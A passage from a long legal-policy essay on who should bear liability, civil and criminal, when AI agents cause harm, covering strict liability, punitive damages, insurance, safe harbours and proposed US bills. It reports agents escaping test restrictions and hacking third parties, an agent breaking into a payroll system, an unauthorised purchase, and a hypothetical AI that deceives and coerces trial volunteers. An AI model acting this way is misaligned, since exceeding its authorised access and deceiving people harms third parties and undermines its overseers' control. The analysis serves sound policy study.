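A developer could fully meet Yao's standard, with confirmation prompts and reliable logs, and still release an agent that empties a firm's payroll account. If the firm sued for negligence, the developer would probably win and the firm would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even without being at fault. American law already applies this rule to some dangerous activities, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that building the most advanced AI systems should be one of them.

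### Dynamite and tigers

Under the American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. A demolition company that follows every rule will still occasionally damage somebody's roof with flying rock, and it has to pay for the repair. Driving kills far more people, but nearly everyone does it, so drivers generally pay only if they were careless.

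The usual justification for strict liability is that negligence law gives a careful blaster no financial reason to consider whether to blast at all. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, relied on this reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He refused to impose strict liability on the company that had shipped the chemical, because ordinary care in maintaining the car would have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate.

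The rule for wild animals such as tigers is similar, but a dog's keeper is strictly liable at common law only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous.

Both rules mainly concern physical harm. The firm in the payroll break-in lost only money, so they would not help it unless a legislature extended them. As they stand, the rules are more relevant when an AI system injures people or destroys property, which is the kind of harm that worries Weil most.

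### Weil's argument about frontier AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developing frontier AI is like using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, because all three can create large risks for other people even when done carefully. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of his main law review article, criticises current law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for rarely allowing courts to award punitive damages, which are damages on top of compensation.

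Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that victims will often be unable to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably do what their developers want. The only precaution certain to work is not building the system, and courts don't normally treat that as part of reasonable care. A developer can therefore impose a serious risk on strangers without being negligent. Weil regards this externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, as the central policy problem of frontier AI. Strict liability would make the developer bear that cost.

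There is some evidence that ordinary precautions are not enough. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against that kind of purchase. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) infers that agents may cause harm even without gross negligence in their design. The incident supports only part of Weil's case, since an unwanted grocery order does not pose a highly significant risk of physical harm.

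The 2026 break-ins are more serious, but some of them fit Posner's reasoning better than Weil's because ordinary care might have prevented them. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after agents had already got past their restrictions, and Anthropic's models reached real companies through a configuration error. Version B of the payroll break-in is a better example for Weil because the developer may have trained and tested the agent as well as anyone knew how.

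### Objections to strict liability

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues in response that developers would only have to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a new agent would earn its developer $50 million and cause $11 million in expected harm. The developer could pay for that harm and still make a profit. If the agent would earn only $5 million, strict liability would keep it off the market, which is a good result if $5 million is all the agent is worth.

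But it may be worth much more than that, because developers rarely capture the full value of what they make. A diagnostic system that saves hundreds of lives might earn its developer only a modest licence fee, yet the developer would pay for every mistake while patients kept most of the benefit. This weakens the reply. Governments could address the problem by subsidising useful research. That would be better than exempting developers from paying for accidents, because an exemption is worth most to whoever takes the biggest risks.

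It is also unclear which systems the rule would cover. Weil limits his proposal to frontier systems whose behaviour developers cannot reliably predict or control, which would exclude simple software such as spam filters. Courts would still have to decide which systems count as frontier systems, and the answer would change every few months.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon is harder to meet. Weil can argue that many people use AI but only a few companies build frontier models, just as many people live in buildings whose foundations someone had to blast. However, according to the restatement's commentary, an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out. Its example is electricity, whose wires run to most buildings. AI is starting to resemble electricity more than blasting. Weil acknowledges that his proposals are much more controversial than his account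 of existing law, and a legislature could adopt them more easily than a court could.

The remaining objection is that developers would have to pay for other people's crimes. The rule on abnormal dangers partly answers this, because it covers only harm that results from what makes the activity abnormal. For Weil, that is mainly the difficulty of predicting and controlling advanced AI. An agent that steals a payroll on a thief's instructions is under the thief's control, so the theft does not result from that difficulty. A 2025 Rhode Island bill drew a similar line. It would have made developers liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human had done it, provided the user had neither intended nor reasonably foreseen it.

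But strict liability has sometimes also covered harm from crimes. In the 1970s, thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and set off a blast to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court held the store's owner liable without proof of fault, because theft is one of the dangers of keeping explosives. The same reasoning could apply to a model's developer if a user orders the model to help him make a weapon he couldn't otherwise make. It applies less well to version A, because people could already rob payrolls without AI.

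### Whether the user is the keeper

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper about AI agents that commit crimes and may hire people to help, Krook (2026) considers treating an agent's user like the keeper of a dangerous animal. He suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 so that a user who knew an agent was dangerous would be strictly liable for what it did after she lost control of it. She might know this because the agent had no safeguards or because it ran on an untested open model.

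Krook then questions his own proposal. An agent may never have done anything dangerous before, and if misalignment is random and sporadic, its user has no warning. The supplier's employee in version B may have sent the agent to chase fifty invoices without incident before it broke into a payroll system while chasing the fifty-first.

This doubt matters if the law treats agents like dogs. Under the Animals Act, the keeper's knowledge is irrelevant for a dangerous species, so a tiger's owner is liable for the harm it does even if it had always been gentle. A legislature could therefore avoid Krook's problem by declaring every agent of a certain capability dangerous, but that would be harsh on users who bought an ordinary office product and couldn't make it safer.

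The developer is a more sensible keeper because it sees far more of the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks into something on one errand in 100,000. A user who gives it 1,000 errands has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. A developer whose customers run 10 million errands a day should expect about 100 cases daily, though it will find them only if it looks. At that scale the rate is steady, so the developer can measure it, reduce it and include the cost of the remaining harm in its prices.

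### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability works only if the defendant can pay. A company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Lawyers and economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might order. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1986 that such defendants take too little care, because they ignore the part of the harm they would never have to pay for.

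Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harms are:

- smaller harm: 1/100 × $100 million = $1 million
- catastrophe: 1/100,000 × $1 trillion = $10 million

The catastrophe is a thousand times less likely, but it accounts for ten elevenths of the expected harm. Suppose the developer is worth $50 billion. A catastrophe would wipe out all of that, but the developer could lose no more, so its expected loss from a catastrophe is only $500,000. Including the smaller harm, the developer expects to pay $1.5 million for a system that does $11 million of expected harm. A $3 million precaution that removed both risks would benefit society, but a developer that considered only damages would not take it.

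This is why Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that compensation cannot deal with most of the danger. The catastrophes he considers include human extinction, which would leave no one to sue. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model state law illustrates the difficulty. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms, without proof of negligence or a defect. According to the institute's summary, it would also void contracts that shift the cost to somebody else, ban forced arbitration, and give victims six years from discovering their injury to sue. These protections would help victims, but they apply to the disasters that a developer is least likely to be able to pay for. Victims of smaller harms would still have to rely on existing law.

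### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for a possible catastrophe in advance, when their systems cause smaller harms that they can afford to pay for. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them without malice or recklessness, if the harm suggests that something much worse could have happened.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill, and their injuries are serious but limited. The developer has been lucky, because a more capable system with the same fault might have hidden it until it could do far more damage.

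In the numerical example, the developer must face $11 million in expected damages, all from a case with a 1 in 100 chance of happening. The damages in that case must therefore be $11 million × 100, or $1.1 billion. Of this, $100 million compensates the victims, and the other $1 billion, ten times the harm they suffered, is punitive.

That ratio is a problem under American constitutional law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million in a case where compensation was $1 million. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It also said that when compensation is substantial, a ratio of one to one may be the most the Constitution allows. The $100 million in compensation here is substantial. The table shows how much of the risk the developer would bear at different ratios,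 counting only what it pays in the smaller case.

| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | Total damages | Expected cost to the developer | Share of the $11 million expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $1 million | 9% |
| 1 | $200 million | $2 million | 18% |
| 9 | $1 billion | $10 million | 91% |
| 10 | $1.1 billion | $11 million | 100% |

A nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would achieve nearly all of what Weil wants, but a one-to-one ratio would achieve very little. The Supreme Court also treats the defendant's blameworthiness as the most important consideration, so a careful developer would have a strong argument against any punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. But under Weil's proposal, nearly all of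 the punitive damages would reflect risks to people outside the case, most of whom would never be harmed.

Weil's supporters can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. The court thus accepted that potential harm can justify a larger award. But it later explained that it had meant potential harm to the claimant, so the precedent would not help much with a catastrophe that threatens everybody.

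Even without these limits, someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the chance in the example is 1 in 10,000, punitive damages should be $10 billion, but if it is 1 in a million, they should be $100 million. Experts might well disagree by more than this factor of 100, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Weil's defenders can fairly reply that leaving the catastrophe out of the damages means assuming its probability is zero, which is probably a worse guess.

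Developers might also respond by preventing the small harms that bring lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. After the clinical trial, for example, a developer could bar its system from recruiting patients, which would not make the system less likely to coerce people in other settings. Responding to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the uninsurable risk, so damages should be high if the measures that prevent one would also prevent the other. A chatbot that misquoted a refund policy would bring little or no extra penalty. An agent that forced its way past security to finish an errand would bring much more, since the same behavior could be disastrous in a more powerful system. The principle is sensible, but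 juries would also have to estimate this correlation, which nobody knows how to measure.

Difficulties like these partly explain why the legal and policy scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a gap-filler until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil disagrees and wants liability to be central. One advantage of liability is that a regulator doesn't need to know which precautions work, because the developer has a reason to find out. But a regulator can stop a dangerous system before anyone gets hurt, which is a large advantage when the harm would be more than any company could pay for.

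### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A government can also make developers buy insurance, as most countries do with drivers. This increases the amount available to victims and keeps out companies that would go bankrupt after an accident. It can also prevent accidents if insurers inspect their customers and charge the careless ones more. According to a notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026), Weil would require more cover for models with more potentially dangerous capabilities and keep punitive damages for the risks that remain uninsurable. A developer whose model could help to design a virus would need far more cover than one whose model wrote advertisements.

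The US nuclear industry has combined insurance with limited liability since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Private insurers would then cover only $60 million per reactor, so the government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the total. Today each site buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators also cannot defend themselves by arguing that they were not at fault.

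The second layer has the added benefit of giving each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, since it stands to lose money through their accidents. A similar pool might encourage AI developers to watch each other, but it would spread the risk much less widely. The United States has more than 90 reactors but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their models might all have the same weakness if they are trained in similar ways.

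The cap is the least attractive part of the precedent. Above $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has promised only to consider helping victims. In the trillion-dollar example, a fund of that size would cover 1.6 per cent of the harm. Such a cap protects the industry from the losses Weil wants it to take into account. Nuclear regulators partly make up for this by licensing and inspecting every plant, so the act is a poor argument for capping the liability of an industry without comparable regulation.

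### What insurers will cover

A duty to insure is useful only if insurers sell the cover, and many have been trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

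Insurers can cope with one company losing hundreds of millions of dollars. They are more afraid of a single fault in a popular AI agent that causes thousands of losses on the same day, because insurance relies on most customers not claiming at once. They also have few past claims to base premiums on, and the agents change faster than claims come in.

Some insurers now cover AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it should. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for those that pass. These policies suit businesses that use agents more than they suit developers of frontier models, whose possible losses are much bigger. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up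 to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure lower. That would pay for the smaller harm in Weil's example but less than a third of the damages he would award. Several states, including California and New York, also don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

The firm with the empty payroll account may have its own insurance, and claiming on it would often be quicker than suing anyone. Crime policies often cover the "fraudulent" use of a computer to transfer money. The thief in version A plainly acted fraudulently, but in version B the insurer might argue that fraud requires dishonest intent and that nobody had any. The responsibility gap could then defeat the firm's insurance claim as well.

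### Limited liability in return for safety measures

Other proposals would instead reduce the liability of developers that take certain safety measures, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbour. Haykel describes it as a "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of lawsuits, and suggests that developers might in return undergo outside audits or publish safety information, for example.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose a model's training and specifications. The shield would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, but a reckless developer would lose it. The shield would not matter in most versions of the payroll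 break-in, because the firm is not the client of a professional who relied on bad AI advice. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, originally offered developers a defence against personal injury claims if state-approved private bodies had certified their models.

The effect on victims depends on the form of protection. Suppose the developer in version B passes an audit in January, and its agent robs the firm in March. Full immunity would leave the firm with nothing. If the audit only created a presumption that the developer had been careful, the firm could still win by showing that the developer had ignored later warnings. A cap on damages would let the firm recover a modest loss in full, but victims of a disaster would recover only part of their losses.

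The best argument for safe harbours is that they reduce the risk to companies of being open. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason not to write down what its tests reveal. Haykel thinks immunity could encourage companies to disclose their practices fully, so that others can spot dangers before they cause harm. Clear conditions also help small companies, which can follow a list of requirements more easily than they can predict what a jury will consider reasonable care.

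Nobody yet knows which safety measures should earn a developer immunity. Operator bought eggs without authorisation despite a safeguard against such purchases. If a law grants immunity for a fixed set of measures, developers have less reason to go beyond them, even when their own researchers know the measures are inadequate. The Institute for Law & AI argues for strict liability on this ground, saying developers should ask how to make their systems safe and not just "what boxes they have to check". Immunity would also leave victims to bear the losses, though they had no say in the arrangement.

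The US Treasury secretary has opposed exempting AI companies from liability, even though the administration favours light regulation. The federal policy framework would still spare developers from paying for a third party's misuse, but this exemption is much narrower because it wouldn't protect them in versions B and C.

A safe harbour is easier to defend if victims can get money from somewhere else. Haykel's third approach, the "net", would pay them from a fund without asking who was at fault. The United States already does this for people injured by vaccines, using a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. A small charge on each agent subscription could repay the firm in versions B and C, even if the developer were bankrupt. But a flat charge costs a careful developer as much as a careless one, so it would compensate victims without giving developers any reason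 to improve. Charging more for agents with bad records would give them some reason, and would make the fund work more like insurance.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would add liability to direct regulation. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and calls this an "ambitious liability regime".

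That description fits version B very well. The firm is a third party, the agent took the action, and nobody intended the break-in. The firm would have to show that the action was unintended, which would be much easier than showing a fault in the agent's training. Version C should qualify too, although the developer might say that it had intended a break-in and the agent chose the wrong company. That argument would be embarrassing to make and ought to fail, since nobody intended an attack on the real firm. The reporter whose money Operator spent on eggs would have a weaker claim, because he was its user and not a third party.

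The outcome in Version A depends on whose intention counts, because the thief intended the theft and the developer did not. If a court considered only the developer's intention, almost every crime committed with an AI agent would be "unintended" and the developer would pay for all of them. If the user's intention counted as well, the thief's intent would protect the developer, as it would have under the Rhode Island bill. The second reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because the victim of an action nobody intended has no offender to pursue.

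This clause would not make a developer any more able to pay for a catastrophe it can't afford. To address that danger, Hashim and colleagues report, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Weil and his critics would each get something, since developers would pay for the harms they can afford and officials would try to prevent harms too large for developers to cover.

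States could presumably still adopt strict liability for catastrophes, or compulsory insurance, since Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill, which would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents.

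The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

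## Criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harm

Rules on damages and insurance determine who pays for the emptied payroll account. Hawley and Murphy's bill would also let prosecutors charge the developer with a crime. Courts already convict companies of manslaughter, bribery and pollution, but prosecutors usually have to find a guilty person and then connect that person to the company. That is difficult when an AI agent broke in without anyone telling it to.

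### How a company commits a crime

Under the American doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The US Supreme Court approved the doctrine in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), after a railway's assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. A company can be convicted even if it forbade the conduct. A purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to an association promoting the city to convention organisers. His manager had told him not to, but in 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the hotel company's conviction.

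In version C of the payroll break-in, the developer has many employees whose acts count as its own, but none of them intended to break into a real firm, and the CFAA requires intention. A prosecutor could try adding together what different employees knew, as an appeals court let a jury do in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) after a bank failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. One of the developer's engineers may have known that the test network had a route to the internet, and another that agents tended to look for one. Combining their knowledge would mean that the company as a whole knew of the risk, but it wouldn't establish an intention that no employee had.

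English law has been narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised cheap washing powder but charged a customer the full price, because the shop manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that he was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that the law now also covers senior managers acting within the scope of their authority. That might include whoever approved the test in version C, but this manager would still need a guilty mind.

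Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closest to covering version C. An employee's act counts as the company's, and a court can find the company's fault in its "corporate culture", which includes the policies and practices of the relevant department. A culture that "tolerated or led to" the breach can be enough. An engineer who starts an agent may "cause" its unauthorised access under Australian law, so a prosecutor could combine that act with a culture of careless testing. But the company must also have authorised or permitted the offence, at least implicitly, and tolerating leaky test networks may not count as permitting break-ins. Prosecutors have rarely relied on corporate culture since parliament passed the code in 1995.

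Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes extending respondeat superior to AI. If a company controlled an AI system and benefited from what it did, the system's conduct would count as the company's, just as an employee's does. Courts would infer the guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe calls this an elegant repair but doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and investigating such cases is complex and expensive.

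Slabe also objects that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt. The Hilton case shows how harsh that could be. A developer that had trained and contained its agent as well as anyone knew how would be as guilty as one that had done nothing. Under Diamantis's rule, even the supplier in version B might be convicted, because it had some control over the agent and benefited when the agent paid the supplier's invoice.

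### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy would change the crime itself. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA, and 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, lists three main provisions:

- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
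- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers, including for conspiracy and attempts.

The provision on operators is odd because it seems to attribute the recklessness to the agent. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan more simply, as making users liable for reckless deployment. The difference would matter for the supplier's employee if she switched off the approval prompts and went to lunch. She may well have been reckless, but she probably didn't know that a break-in would follow.

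For developers, "should have known" is a negligence standard, so a company can be liable even if nobody there wanted a break-in. The developer also doesn't have to know that its agent is likely to hack anyone, only that it can. Frontier developers routinely measure this ability, so most would meet the condition automatically, and a trial would mainly be about their safeguards.

In version B, the supplier's employee had no warning, so she would not be liable under either reading of the provision on operators. The developer's guilt would depend on whether it should have made the agent ask before entering another firm's payroll system. In version C, the developer knew that its agent could hack, because it was testing that ability. Leaving the test network connected to the internet looks like a missing safeguard.

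The developer in version C is also the operator, so it could also be liable on that ground if its staff had seen agents escape before. Hawley has called the test that led to the Hugging Face attack "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Elimu Kajunju's argument that only the first company could plead ignorance would be weaker under this bill. Even the first company whose agent hacked a stranger would be liable if it knew what the agent could do and lacked reasonable safeguards. It could still argue that nobody can reasonably be expected to guard against a kind of escape that no one has seen. That argument would have been somewhat plausible from OpenAI in May 2026, but much less so by July, when its own alarms had gone off. OpenAI's case is hypothetical because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct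 that was not a crime at the time.

The powers for state attorneys general could matter a lot, since the Justice Department has shown little interest in prosecuting and several states have already pursued OpenAI. These powers would probably be civil, because federal statutes usually let state attorneys general sue rather than prosecute. The references to conspiracy and attempts are more useful against the thief in version A than against a careless developer, because both normally require intent.

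Reports from early October disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, said they had "announced" the legislation. Graham reported the same day that they had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote on 2 October that they were planning to. Congress has not passed the bill.

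Hawley may struggle to persuade his fellow Republicans. At the hearing he chaired on 30 September, two of them, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to compete with China. But some senators are willing to support criminal penalties for AI companies in other settings. In April 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill would penalise companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or commit violence.

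### Britain's failure-to-prevent offences

In Britain, a company can already be guilty of some crimes even if none of its managers is. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament created similar offences for tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023, though the fraud offence applies only to large organisations. The prosecutor must prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but the company needs to show only on the balance of probabilities that its procedures were reasonable.

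These offences still require a human associated with the company, such as an employee or contractor, to have committed the bribery or fraud, even if nobody prosecutes that person. Fraud requires human dishonesty, so if a British company's AI agent tricked a bank into emptying a payroll account without anyone telling it to, the company would probably not be guilty of failing to prevent fraud.

Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws as a policy adviser in Australia, proposes an offence for AI without this requirement. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct had caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially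 a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

| | UK failure to prevent fraud | AI Agent Accountability Act, for developers | Slabe's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | Someone acting for the company commits fraud | An agent hacks a computer | An AI system causes harm above a threshold |
| Is a human offender necessary? | Yes | No | No |
| The company's fault | It lacked reasonable procedures | It lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | It lacked reasonable precautions |
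| Who has to prove what | The company must prove that its procedures were reasonable | The prosecutor, presumably, must prove fault | The company must prove that its precautions were reasonable |

In versions B and C, if the loss was large enough, the developer would be convicted unless it could justify its precautions. The loss of one firm's payroll might fall below the threshold. The supplier in version B would not be guilty because it did not develop the agent. That is fair in this case, but the rule would also spare a company that ran someone else's model with no safeguards. Hawley and Murphy's bill could cover that company as an operator.

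Slabe's offence may also apply to version A, because it requires precautions against a system "materially assisting or encouraging" harm. The developer would then have to show that it had tried to make the agent refuse orders to steal. The thief's guilt would not protect the developer from liability, though it sometimes would in a negligence case.

The company holds the logs and test results, which is a practical reason to make it prove that it took care. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, but legislatures can make defendants prove some defences. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), for example, the US Supreme Court let the state require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. A defendant might still object that the prosecutor should have to prove carelessness, because it is the whole of the wrongdoing in Slabe's offence.

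### What a conviction adds to damages

Slabe argues that a conviction publicly condemns what the company did, whereas damages only move money between two parties. But a conviction probably would not satisfy people who want someone punished. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £500 million to settle British charges that included failing to prevent bribery. Two years later the Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation without charging any individual. The outcome was much like the unpopular bank fines that Danaher describes.

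A conviction is more useful when the court can use it to change how the company behaves. Slabe suggests orders to withdraw a model or hold back a capability, and probation that requires the company to build a supervised compliance programme. Banking provides a precedent, since wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme is a US federal crime. TD Bank pleaded guilty over such failures in 2024 and accepted five years' probation and an outside monitor. Prosecutors had to show that the failures were wilful, which is more than careless, but not that the bank wanted anyone to launder money.

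According to 葉, Murphy also wants executives to face consequences, possibly including jail. The threat of prison works on executives even when a catastrophe would leave their company unable to pay damages.

American courts have occasionally convicted executives for violations they did not know about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over mislabelled and adulterated shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Under these rulings, an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to, though he can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent it.

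If Congress applied that rule to AI agents, the developer's chief executive in version C could be guilty even if she had never heard of the test, because she had the power to require isolated networks. General Yamashita was executed under a similar doctrine, command responsibility. Such liability is easier to accept when the penalty is small, and Park's fine was $250. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated.

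A fairer rule would allow longer sentences for executives only with proof that they had seen warnings and ignored them. Applied to the events of June 2026, this rule would focus on who at a developer heard that agents were escaping and had the authority to stop the tests, and it would not punish a chief executive merely for being in charge.

The best argument for prosecution may be that some victims don't sue. Slabe points out that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may also have recovered its losses privately. A prosecutor can act for the public even when the victim would rather stay on good terms with the company that harmed it.

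But the offence Slabe proposes might not have covered that attack. He asks how many near misses society will tolerate, and a near miss is unlikely to cause enough harm to meet a high threshold. A threshold low enough to include near misses would also expose developers to prosecution for fairly minor accidents. Hawley and Murphy's bill avoids this difficulty for developers by focusing on the hacking and the missing safeguards.

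### Objections to punishing without intent

Some people who want to hold developers responsible for their agents prefer civil law to criminal law. Paul Ohm told senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit its use. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA for cyberattacks by agents, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Victims would receive money without a court having to convict anyone of a crime.

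The criminal label is a problem when nobody intended any harm. Slabe accepts that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He says a responsible lab "would have little to worry about" under his proposal, but this is true only if the lab can prove how careful it was. A small developer that took sensible precautions but kept poor records could lose a case that a large one with a compliance department would win.

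"Should have known" in Hawley and Murphy's bill may be a lower standard than the gross carelessness that the Model Penal Code requires. If the CFAA's existing penalties applied, a person who carelessly released an agent could face the same maximum sentence as a deliberate hacker.

Punishing only the company avoids sending careless people to prison, but other people still suffer. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm collapsed, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because jurors had not been properly told that they could convict only if the firm's staff knew they were doing wrong, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Probation and supervised reform are better suited to a careless developer, since they can correct the fault without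 destroying the company.

Fear of prosecution may also make companies hide incidents. The new chief executive of Skansen Interiors, a small British refurbishment contractor, dismissed two people and went to the police after discovering that the firm had paid bribes to win work. Prosecutors still charged the company with failing to prevent bribery, and in 2018 a jury rejected its defence that its procedures had been adequate. The company was dormant by then and received no punishment, but a solvent company in the same position would have had good reason to regret reporting itself.

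AI developers would be in a similar position under a new criminal law. A company that searched old records like those that revealed the Medicare breach could find evidence that is then used to convict it. Prosecutors could promise leniency to companies that report quickly. A legislature could go further and make prompt reporting a condition of the defence, so that a company that concealed an incident could not use its precautions to defend itself.

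It is also hard to say what counts as a reasonable safeguard. The British government's guidance on preventing bribery and fraud recommends steps such as assessing risks, training staff and monitoring whether the procedures work. Companies have long experience of bribery and know roughly what to look for. AI agents are much newer, and a safeguard that works now may fail against a model released six months later. A jury that knew about the Hugging Face attack might easily call OpenAI's repairs after the July outage inadequate, though the people who approved them may have thought they were sufficient.

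Official standards would give developers fairer warning. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, told the Senate hearing that independent researchers should have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. He also wants developers to preserve their agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call. An agency could turn recommendations like these into guidance and update it as models improve. Following the guidance should count in a developer's favour but not guarantee an acquittal, because a developer may know from its own tests that the recommended safeguards don't work on its latest agent.

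## Treating the AI system itself as bound by law

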